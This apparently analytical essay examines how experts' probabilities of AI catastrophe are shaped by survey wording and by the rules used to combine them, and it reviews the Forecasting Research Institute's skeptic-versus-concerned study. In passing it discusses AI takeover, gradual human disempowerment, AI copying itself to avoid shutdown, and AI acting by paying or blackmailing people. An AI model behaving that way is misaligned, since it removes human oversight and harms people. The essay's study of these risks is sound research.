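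In another experiment, 52 experienced doctors read about a man who had suffered a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living for one to ten years, or living longer. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. The doctors apparently gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the unnamed alternatives. The problem disappeared when there were only two possibilities. One group of medical students gave the same patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay, and a separate group gave him a 21% chance of dying during it.

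If AI researchers behave like these doctors, asking one group about a sudden takeover, another about gradual disempowerment, and others about war and misuse would produce shares that add up to far more than 100%. Asking only about a sudden takeover, or only about gradual disempowerment, would make that pathway look too likely.

The number of separate entries may matter more than the amount of text. Slovic and colleagues report that adding detail within a branch of the car tree made little difference, but splitting one branch into two made people attribute about 30% more failures to the same problems. So a survey with one entry for gradual disempowerment and three for kinds of takeover could understate the probability of the gradual pathway, even if every description were equally thorough.

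### Undramatic causes

Slovic and colleagues also describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how often 41 causes of death occur. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. They thought homicide was about as common as death from stroke, which was around 11 times as common. The causes they overestimated were mostly dramatic, while those they underestimated kill one person at a time and are common in nonfatal forms.

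Newspapers showed a similar imbalance. Two American papers published about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The papers' coverage correlated strongly with people's estimates (about 0.70), but this doesn't show that the coverage caused them, because editors may also print what readers already find frightening.

When researchers asked people to estimate how many deaths different causes produce, people tended to overestimate deaths from murder and underestimate deaths from diabetes. They may underrate gradual disempowerment too, because it would consist of many small losses, most of them harmless by themselves, and few would make the news. However, the researchers could check those estimates against death statistics, and nobody has statistics on AI catastrophes.

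### Small risks over many years

A small annual risk becomes substantial if it lasts. If the risk of an irreversible loss of control were 0.5% every year, the risk over 75 years would be:

1 − 0.995⁷⁵ ≈ 31%

The best-known illustration is about seat belts. Slovic and colleagues calculated that an American driver had about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of dying on any one trip and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disabling injury. Over 50 years and roughly 40,000 trips, the chances rise to about 1% and 33%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime risks viewed seat belts more favorably than people who considered one trip at a time.

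That result suggests people don't add up small risks unprompted. The evidence is fairly weak, because the study measured attitudes instead of probabilities and the researchers didn't know whether anyone would go on to wear a seat belt.

The expert panel's forecasts for rapid AI progress have a pattern that this kind of error could produce. The medians are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. That averages about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050, but only about 0.1% a year after that. If the earlier rate had continued, the figure for 2100 would have been about 14%.

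A good innocent explanation, though, is that someone who mainly fears a sudden takeover may expect the danger to pass once humanity has survived the first few decades of powerful AI. This is less convincing for gradual pathways, where each loss of human influence makes the next one easier, so the annual risk should rise. Experts also prefer round numbers, which makes them more likely to answer 10% than 14%.

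### Whether AI forecasters make these mistakes

Researchers have tested some of these effects on AI forecasts, but no test has compared sudden and gradual pathways. AI Impacts varied the deadline, the named cause and the listed alternatives, and its results for the last two fit support theory. But people can lose control of AI suddenly or gradually, so the results don't show which pathway's estimates the wording raises more.

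The evidence for the fault-tree effect, the bias towards dramatic causes and the failure to add up small risks comes from other fields, so applying them to AI forecasts is an inference. The limited evidence on whether AI forecasters overlook missing branches suggests that they don't. In the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers, "other scenarios" had the highest median of any option, at 20%. A person who replied to Christiano's 2023 estimates gave 33% to events not fitting any of the reply's categories. Neither the survey nor the reply had a comparison group, so these specialists may still have given "other" too little weight, but they clearly knew their lists were incomplete.

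### Reasons for a low weight

Experts may also give slow failures little weight because they deserve little. One reason is that slow harm leaves time for people to correct it. Suppose that in every decade there is a 30% chance that people notice they are losing control and reverse it. The chance that they fail for five decades in a row is:

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

Small chances of rescue add up over time, just as small risks do, but on a gradual pathway later decades offer less chance of rescue because people lose the means to respond. If the chance is 30% in the first decade, then 20%, 10%, 5% and finally zero in the fifth, the chance of failure over the same 50 years is 48%. The overall chance of rescue therefore depends on how long people keep the means to respond, which could be much shorter than the time until anyone dies.

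A commenter on Critch's 2024 post argued that people could correct a slow decline because most economic and political power belongs to those who would strongly oppose human extinction. The difficulty is getting them to agree that extinction is coming and on what to do about it. AI could help with both, and if the decline takes many years, they would have that help throughout. This is a strong argument against slow extinction but a weaker one against disempowerment, because the people with most of the power may not mind if everybody else loses theirs.

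Another of Critch's readers argued that AI able to replace people could also kill them quickly. If so, the longer gradual disempowerment takes, the more likely it is that a sudden catastrophe happens first. If the risk of a sudden catastrophe is 3% a year and gradual disempowerment takes 30 years, the chance of avoiding a sudden catastrophe for that long is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%.

But AI that could seize power might not try to, so an economy full of capable, obedient AI might face a much lower annual risk than 3%. The commenters on Critch's post disagreed about whether humanity would reach that stage. One agreed with Critch that early loss of control was not clearly the bigger danger, arguing that overseeing the first powerful systems might be technically easy and that frightened people would probably prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Another replied that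 people wouldn't be frightened enough, since the leaders of the major AI companies were excited about an intelligence explosion and working towards one. Anyone who finds the second view more convincing has a good reason to give gradual pathways a small share.

Another reason for optimism is the robustness of society, which the person who left 33% unassigned relied on. Christiano answered that he considered the world reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures, because these have no outer feedback loop "keeping things on the rails". If people start dying, the survivors can see the problem and have every reason to act, whereas a loss of influence may raise no obvious alarm and leaves those who notice it with less power to respond. The critic agreed with all of this. Robustness therefore supports low estimates of mass death but is only weak evidence against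 permanent disempowerment.

A person's values can also justify a low estimate. The same critic thought that in about half of takeover scenarios, many people would live reasonable lives. Someone who doesn't consider that a catastrophe isn't making a psychological error, and better survey questions wouldn't change their answer.

The psychological evidence could also mean that gradual scenarios are given too much weight. If splitting a category makes it seem more likely, then describing gradual disempowerment separately for the economy, culture and the state could make people overestimate it. Very long lists make this worse, because someone who gives each of 100 items at least a 1% chance, and treats them as independent, must accept at least a 63% chance that one or more of them happens.

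Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about nuclear waste by going through all the unlikely ways it could leak. The listeners may leave more worried, because they hadn't realized so many things could go wrong. The psychologists concluded that vividness can exaggerate the public's fears and also hide possible failures from experts, but they didn't say which side was closer to the truth about nuclear power. Their car experiments have the same limitation. They compared the answers of people who saw incomplete fault trees with those of people who saw the full one, but didn't check either set against repair records. The results show that the answers were inconsistent, but don't prove that the full tree gave the right ones.

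There is a strong case that published estimates leave out slow failures, at least when the question counts deaths or has an early deadline. It is plausible but unproven that experts themselves underrate slow failures.

### Measuring the bias

A survey experiment could settle part of this. Researchers would randomly assign AI specialists to four groups and ask them how likely existential catastrophe from AI is. The question would have no deadline, and its definition of catastrophe would include permanent disempowerment without deaths. The first group would estimate only the total probability. The second would give separate estimates for a sudden pathway and "any other way", the third for a gradual pathway and "any other way", and the fourth for a sudden pathway, a gradual pathway and anything else.

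Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, so the two pathways should have equally long descriptions and one line each. The form would also need a rule for hard cases, such as a long handover that ends in a revolt, or respondents would sort them differently. The mean answers might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Sudden | Gradual | Any other way | Total |
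|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | – | – | – | 9% |
| Sudden named | 8% | – | 2% | 10% |
| Gradual named | – | 6% | 5% | 11% |
| Both named | 7% | 5% | 1% | 13% |

Catastrophes other than sudden ones get a total of 6% when the form names both pathways and 2% when it names only the sudden one, a loss of two-thirds. But sudden catastrophes also lose probability when the form doesn't name them. Catastrophes other than gradual ones get 8% when the form names both pathways and 5% when it names only the gradual one, a loss of three-eighths. Only the difference between the two losses would be evidence of a particular bias against slow failures. A survey without the "gradual named" version would exaggerate the bias because it couldn't measure the second loss.

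The experiment is feasible with a smaller sample than that of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, 400 people per version, or 1,600 in total, would be enough to detect a four-point difference about four times out of five. Researchers could also ask some respondents to imagine 1,000 possible futures and say in how many each catastrophe happens, because Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking distorts judgments of frequency less than judgments of probability.

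Testing whether specialists add up small risks would require another random split, with half estimating the risk in a typical year and half estimating it for the next 75 years as a whole. A 0.5% yearly risk compounds to about 31% over 75 years, so if the first group said 0.5% and the second said 10%, at least one answer would have to be wrong.

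## How are many estimates combined into one?

A survey or panel produces a list of probabilities, which an aggregation rule turns into one number. The choice of rule hardly matters when the estimates are close together. But estimates of AI catastrophe often differ by a factor of several hundred, and the same list can then give 4% under one rule and 17% under another.

### Mean, median and geometric mean

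Suppose five experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 17.2%, and the median is 5%.

A less familiar rule is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the fifth root (because there are five experts) and converts the result back to a probability:

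(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/4 × 3/2)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0457

0.0457 ÷ 1.0457 ≈ 4.4%

Forecasters also call this "averaging log odds", because averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result.

Changing one answer at a time shows who has influence under each rule:

| Change | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| 60% becomes 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
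| 5% becomes 10% | 18.2% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 17.2% | 5% | 1.1% |

The highest estimate contributes 12 of the 17.2 percentage points in the arithmetic mean. Changing the lowest estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million barely affects the arithmetic mean, but it cuts the geometric mean by three-quarters, because the geometric mean reflects proportional changes. The median is the middle estimate, so it would still be 5% if the two highest estimates were 6% and 7%.

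A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are. This is a problem for surveys because at least one in twenty of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' basic question in 2023 gave 0% or something very close to it. An analyst who wants a geometric mean has to replace the zeros with a small number, and the choice of number can change the result a lot, as the last row of the table shows.

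The arithmetic mean is the right rule if one expert's view of the world is roughly correct, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert it is. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, gives this as its main justification for the rule. The geometric mean makes more sense if every expert has real evidence and the extreme answers come from people with especially strong evidence. If new evidence doubles every expert's odds, it also doubles the pooled odds, so the analyst gets the same result by combining the estimates before or after the update. But an expert can also give an extreme answer out of carelessness, and the geometric mean doesn't protect against that. The median does, but it ignores how far away the other answers are.

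On ordinary questions, the geometric mean of odds does slightly better than the median or the arithmetic mean. For 899 resolved yes-or-no questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.138 for the arithmetic mean, 0.134 for the median and 0.130 for the geometric mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule did, and lowered the geometric mean's score to 0.116. The answer to 36% of these questions was yes, so the results provide little evidence about which rule is best for events that may have a probability below 1%.

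### Samotsvety's forecasts

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, usually combines its members' estimates with the geometric mean of odds. In 2024, six members estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Their answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, and Samotsvety reported a pooled estimate of 9.7%. The median of the same answers is 13% and the arithmetic mean is 17.3%, so another group could have reported nearly twice the risk without anybody changing their mind. (A million deaths in a year is far short of an existential catastrophe.)

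One member wrote that their estimate varied with their mood between 0.2% and 20%, and joked about taking the geometric average. That would give 2.2%, while the arithmetic mean is 10.1%. The choice of averaging rule can therefore matter even when combining a single person's estimates.

Samotsvety (2022) asked 11 of its members for the probability that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came before advanced AI. The answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group discarded the highest and lowest answers, took the geometric mean of the odds for the rest, and reported 25%.

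Discarding the highest and lowest answers can change the pooled estimate, even though it treats both ends alike. For the six answers from 2024, it would raise the estimate from 9.7% to 11%, because in odds the 1% is further from the other answers than the 40% is.

The choice of people mattered at least as much. Five of the 11 members had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining, and their pooled estimate was 14%. That figure is based on three people's estimates, because the highest and lowest were discarded.

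### Pushing the result away from 50%

An average can be too cautious when people have different evidence. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden's *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. Two experts each watch one toss and see heads. Each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, so any average of their answers is also two-thirds. That is right if they both watched the same toss. But if they watched different tosses, together they have seen two heads, and the correct answer is three-quarters.

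Extremizing tries to correct for this by pushing the pooled forecast further from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the five experts' pooled estimate falls from 4.4% to about 1%:

0.0457^1.5 ≈ 0.0098

Extremizing often improves forecasts on questions that resolve. Ville Satopää and colleagues studied about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions in 2014, and found that the best power was between 1.2 and 3.9. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 1.5 improved the geometric mean's Brier score from 0.130 to 0.126. A power of 2.5, tested on a slightly smaller set, made it marginally worse. Both tests chose or compared powers after the outcomes were known, which makes extremizing look better than it would have in advance. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows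 that even in theory extremizing can make a forecast worse, although in its model a pooled forecast needs extremizing more often than not.

For rare events, 50% is an odd reference point for extremizing. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) defines extremizing as moving a forecast away from the prior, the probability people would give before seeing any specific evidence. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) has a similar example, in which the average forecast is 30% and the usual rate of rain is 20%, so moving the forecast away from 50% would lower it when it should rise.

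Nobody knows the right prior for an AI catastrophe, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose the five experts would all have said 1% before seeing any evidence, which is odds of 0.0101. Their pooled odds are about 4.5 times as high, so extremizing with the same power of 1.5 gives:

0.0101 × 4.5^1.5 ≈ 0.097

This is a probability of about 9%. The same five answers can therefore give 1% or 9%, depending on the prior, which can't be determined from any record of past events.

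The experts may also have little separate evidence to add together. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), argues that some kind of average is sensible when people's evidence overlaps heavily. Most of Samotsvety's members had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and the group discussed it section by section over several weeks, so their evidence was more shared than separate.

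The best power to use for extremizing also depends on how underconfident the forecasters are, which analysts can learn only from resolved questions. Without resolved questions, extremizing an estimate of existential catastrophe mostly adds another assumption.

### Giving more weight to accurate people

All of these rules treat a careful forecaster and a careless one alike. Cooke's method, which its users also call the classical model, weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers the organizers know and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a range of plausible values instead of one guess. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), the weights depend on two scores:

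- **Calibration** measures whether the true answers fall inside an expert's ranges as often as they should. About nine in ten should fall inside ranges that the expert is 90% sure of.
- **Informativeness** is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving ranges wide enough to include everything.

The method multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. It works most naturally when the seed questions closely resemble the real ones. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator based the seed questions on past changes in food prices and then asked about future changes.

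Evidence that the weights help is mixed. Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens compared them with equal weights in 45 experiments, but as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, they scored the results with the same formula and the same seed questions that had produced the weights. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) tested the method on new questions in simulations with eight experts and 20 seed questions. Basic performance weights cut the error by 13–19% compared with equal weights. A version that optimizes the weights gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts and gained little or nothing.

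If that happened with the five experts here, the "group" estimate could be almost anything from 0.1% to 60%, depending on who did best on the seed questions. A small set of questions can't reliably identify the best expert. The 2020 comparison cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

Still, equal weights have a drawback when some panel members are much worse than others. In a test with panels of AI models, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that simple averaging did well when every model was strong but became fragile when unreliable models were added. Cooke's method could identify the unreliable models from their answers to seed questions.

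AI catastrophe has no close equivalent of past food prices for testing forecasters. Organizers could ask about next year's AI systems, but someone who answers those questions well may still misjudge whether governments will keep control of AI systems. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on shorter-term questions, so weights based on those questions would have done little to show which group to trust about extinction. Samotsvety weights forecasters more crudely, by inviting mainly people with strong records, which in effect gives those it leaves out a weight of zero.

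### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

The choice between arithmetic and geometric means became the center of an argument in 2022, when Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates's paper, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, used a chain of steps similar to Carlsmith's but assumed that somebody builds human-level AI. In a survey, 42 readers of web forums where people discuss AI risk gave a probability for each step.

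Multiplying the geometric-mean answers for the steps gave 18.7%. Bates thought this was misleading because it didn't reflect how much people disagreed about each step. He instead used a simulation that picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans haven't found alien civilizations.

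A single low answer keeps the product low, even when the other answers are high. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give about 1.3%, and an answer of 100% for the last step leaves that total unchanged. Just over half of the simulated chains ended below 3%, while about 5% ended at 50% or higher. The geometric mean of odds for all the chains was 1.6%. Bates concluded that the risk is probably low but might be very high.

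Critics accepted the arithmetic but not the use of 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. Suppose an airline has equal numbers of two kinds of aircraft, one that crashes on 0.1% of flights and another that crashes on 40%. A passenger who doesn't know which kind she is boarding has about a 20% chance of crashing, which is the arithmetic mean of the two rates. The geometric mean of odds gives only 2.5%, and an insurer that based its prices on that figure would soon go bankrupt.

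The arithmetic mean of Bates's simulated chains was 9.65%, almost the same as the 9.74% from multiplying the arithmetic-mean answers for the steps. Uncertainty about the steps therefore doesn't lower the overall probability of catastrophe, but it makes the typical chain safer and a few chains much more dangerous. The geometric mean gives those few chains little weight.

Decisions usually depend on the arithmetic mean, because the expected benefit of a precaution is proportional to the probability of the harm it prevents. Suppose a $20 billion precaution would prevent a $1 trillion disaster, and two equally credible experts put the chance of the disaster at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, so the precaution is worth about $50 billion. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, which makes the precaution worth only about $10 billion, less than it costs. Using the geometric mean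 would also let one expert who was very confident of safety veto almost any precaution. If the second expert's estimate fell to one in a billion, the precaution would be worth only about $10 million by this method, even though the first expert's estimate was still 10%.

The simulation also combined different people's answers, which assumes that a person's answer about one step is unrelated to their answer about the next. But people who are optimistic about alignment may also be optimistic about containing a dangerous system. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the arithmetic mean rose to 17.3% and the geometric mean to 2.3%. Bates called this the strongest argument against applying the method to AI risk, but thought the dependence between answers was too weak to overturn the main conclusion.

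A few very low answers also greatly lowered the geometric mean. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step, the mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Bates cared more about the spread of possible risks than about which average to use, and the argument about spread is more convincing. In an analogy from the discussion of the essay, a buyer hears that houses in the neighborhood have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that the chance is 50% for houses wired by one bad electrician and only 1% for the others. The buyer's overall risk may still be 10%, but the best step now is to find out who wired the house. Similarly, Bates wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, particularly by studying whether people could contain a misbehaving system. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) also recommends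 that policymakers describe uncertainty in other ways, because experts' probabilities rest on so little empirical evidence.

As a single probability, though, Bates's data give roughly 10% to 17%. The 1.6% describes a typical simulated chain, not the overall probability.

### Combining estimates of pathways

Dividing the risk between pathways adds another requirement, which is that the parts should add up to the total. Only the arithmetic mean guarantees this. Suppose three experts divide the risk between sudden, gradual and other pathways like this:

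| Expert or rule | Sudden | Gradual | Other | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Expert 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 27% | 27% | 27% | 81% |
| Arithmetic mean | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

The median estimate for every pathway is low, even though each expert considers one pathway very likely. The medians from the 2020 survey of AI safety researchers had the same problem.

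An analyst can rescale the results to add up to 100%, but with geometric means the answer then depends on how many entries the form splits each pathway into. Suppose two experts both give the sudden pathway 50% and the gradual one 50%. One splits the gradual share into 45% for economic disempowerment and 5% for political disempowerment, and the other does the reverse. If the form has a single entry for gradual pathways, their pooled share is 50%. If it has two, pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives 50% for the sudden pathway and about 17% for each gradual one. After rescaling, the total gradual share is only 41%, although both experts said 50%.

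The arithmetic mean avoids these problems, but an analyst still has to decide what to average. Take an expert who puts the total risk at 50% and the gradual share at 20%, and another who puts the total at 1% and the gradual share at 80%. The average of their shares is 50%. But the first expert's gradual risk is 10% and the second's is 0.8%, for an average of 5.4%, while the average of their totals is 25.5%:

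5.4% ÷ 25.5% ≈ 21%

Both 50% and 21% are correct answers, but to different questions:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do these experts divide the risk, on average? | Average the two shares | 50% |
| How likely is a gradual catastrophe? | Average the two gradual risks | 5.4% |
| If there is a catastrophe, how likely is it to be gradual? | Divide the average gradual risk by the average total | 21% |

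The last two answers assume that the experts start out equally credible. The 21% is much closer to the pessimist's share because a catastrophe would be evidence that the pessimist was right. The pessimist considered a catastrophe 50 times as likely as the optimist did, so if one happened, the pessimist's view would deserve about 98% of the weight.

Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing gradual disempowerment needs the 5.4% estimate. Multiplying the average total by the average share would give 12.75%, more than twice as much, even though both averages are correct.

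Calculating the last two answers requires both the total and the shares from each expert. The 2020 survey asked only for shares, so it shows how specialists divided the risk on average, but not how likely they thought a gradual catastrophe was.

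## Why do AI specialists and trained forecasters disagree?

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't taken in the arguments for worrying about AI, while others suspected that the experts talked mostly to people who agreed with them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, partly to test such suspicions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

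### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the size of the gap between the groups is weak evidence of how far specialists and forecasters disagree in general, and it is more informative that the gap changed so little.

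The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. An AI takeover that left a large and prosperous population wouldn't count.

The skeptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most attended question sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

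| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the debate explains little of this change. Three of the six cited the attention that governments and the public had begun to give AI risk that spring. A fourth had learned that the arrival of humans was less deadly for other species than they had thought. A fifth was no less worried about losing control to AI, but had moved some probability to takeovers that leave people alive, which the study didn't count.

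Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration on scientific disputes report somewhat more change in beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed 29 of them. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. But those scholars could run studies together and look at the results, while the participants in the AI project mostly had to rely on arguments about the future.

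### Base rates, speed and the difficulty of killing everyone

At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side. Each group described the other's case much as the other group did, so they seem to have understood each other even though they still disagreed.

The skeptics and the concerned group clearly started from different priors. The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who share a prior, know each other's estimates and know each other to be rational must end up with the same estimate. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has been around for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most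 continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both comparisons use real events, but neither fits AI very well. The skeptics' comparison is weakened by the fact that no earlier technology could make plans, and the concerned group's by the fact that those mammals didn't design humans, whereas people are designing AI.

Skeptics also thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Depending on which of these is assumed, a series of 50% estimates can produce a risk of 1.6% or 87.5%.

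The skeptics and the concerned participants largely agreed about when AI will become capable, but disagreed about what happens next. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The median concerned participant expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%.

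Skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They thought robots would improve more slowly than software and that companies would take a long time to adopt either. The concerned group replied that AI would speed up AI research, and that a system without a body could still act through computers or by paying and blackmailing people.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD on podcast debates, sorts the premises in arguments over AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In the institute's project, everyone used the same definition of catastrophe and made similar forecasts of AI's abilities. Much of the remaining disagreement was over causal premises about what those abilities would lead to.

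Skeptics also stressed how hard it would be to kill people in every remote place on Earth. The institute also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which partly tests how much this difficulty mattered. The median skeptic gave that 1%, about eight times their final estimate for existential catastrophe, and the median concerned participant gave 32%. The concerned estimate was 32 times the skeptical one, compared with 167 times for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points grew from about 20 to 31. The difficulty of finding the last survivors explains part of the skeptics' very low estimates, but skeptics also doubted that AI would kill most people.

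The skeptics were doubtful partly because they thought that few of the goals an AI system could have would require everyone's death, and that violence has serious drawbacks even for a powerful system. The concerned group answered with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to compete with people for resources. No experiment available in 2023 could settle this disagreement, and the skeptics gave little weight to arguments without experimental support.

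### A thousand years instead of a century

A participant suggested the institute's question about the next thousand years. It covered extinction caused by AI through misuse, intention or accident; the loss of more than half the population; and very low human well-being, caused either by people misusing AI or by AI itself. "Very low" meant below 4 on a ten-point scale on which the median country scored 5.7.

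| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned (median) | Skeptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The totals usually quoted, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, come from subtracting the last row from 100%. Adding the medians for the three periods instead gives 39% and 39.6%, which are nearly the same. The groups do converge, but not completely, since at least three-quarters of the concerned group gave a total above the skeptics' 30%.

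The first row separates the effect of widening the range of outcomes from that of extending the deadline. Widening the outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline raises the skeptics' median from 0.12% to 7.6% and the concerned group's from 20% to 35%. The ratio between the groups falls from 167 to less than 5, and extending the deadline then reduces it to 1.3. The gap in percentage points, however, first widens from 20 to 27 and narrows to 10 only when the deadline is extended.

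The skeptics thought very low well-being was more likely before 2100 than mass death. Their median estimates were about 0.06% for the three kinds of extinction together, 1% for losing half the population and 6.5% for very low well-being. The concerned group's medians were 15.5%, 5% and 3%. The skeptics also gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable for most of humanity, for example through a global surveillance state, compared with the concerned group's 2%.

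The groups also have opposite expectations about what happens if humanity gets through this century. The chance of a bad outcome between 2100 and 2200, given none before, is:

Concerned: 3% ÷ 65% ≈ 5%

Skeptics: 12% ÷ 92.4% ≈ 13%

For the period after 2200, the same calculation gives about 2% and 25%. These figures are rough because they combine medians, but they suggest that the concerned group expects most of the danger to come fairly soon, around the arrival of powerful AI, while the skeptics expect a smaller danger that persists.

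If gradual pathways matter, we would expect the danger to last for centuries, so a skeptic's 0.12% is not evidence that slow failures are unlikely. The thousand-year answers don't give a probability of gradual catastrophe, because they include sudden disasters and declines from which humanity could recover, but leave out a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost their influence. Forecasts of when AI will displace humans come closer to measuring disempowerment, but some participants didn't think this displacement would necessarily be bad. Nobody has shown that people can forecast a century ahead, let alone a thousand years.

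### What would change their minds

The participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute collected forecasts on the most promising ones. It ranked them by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their estimate.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts existential catastrophe from AI at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. Her answers are consistent, because they average out to her current estimate:

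0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

Alice can't expect the answer to push her estimate up or down on average, but she can expect it to move, by 8 points in one case and 4.3 in the other. The institute measures such moves on a logarithmic scale, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If *p* is the old estimate and *q* the new one, the size of the move is:

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

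With logarithms to base 10, this comes to 0.00797 if AI shows the ability and 0.00266 if it doesn't. Weighting each by its probability gives the value of information:

0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 ≈ 0.0045

A question that told Alice for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.217. Her question scores about 2% of that, which would still have ranked it among the concerned group's best questions.

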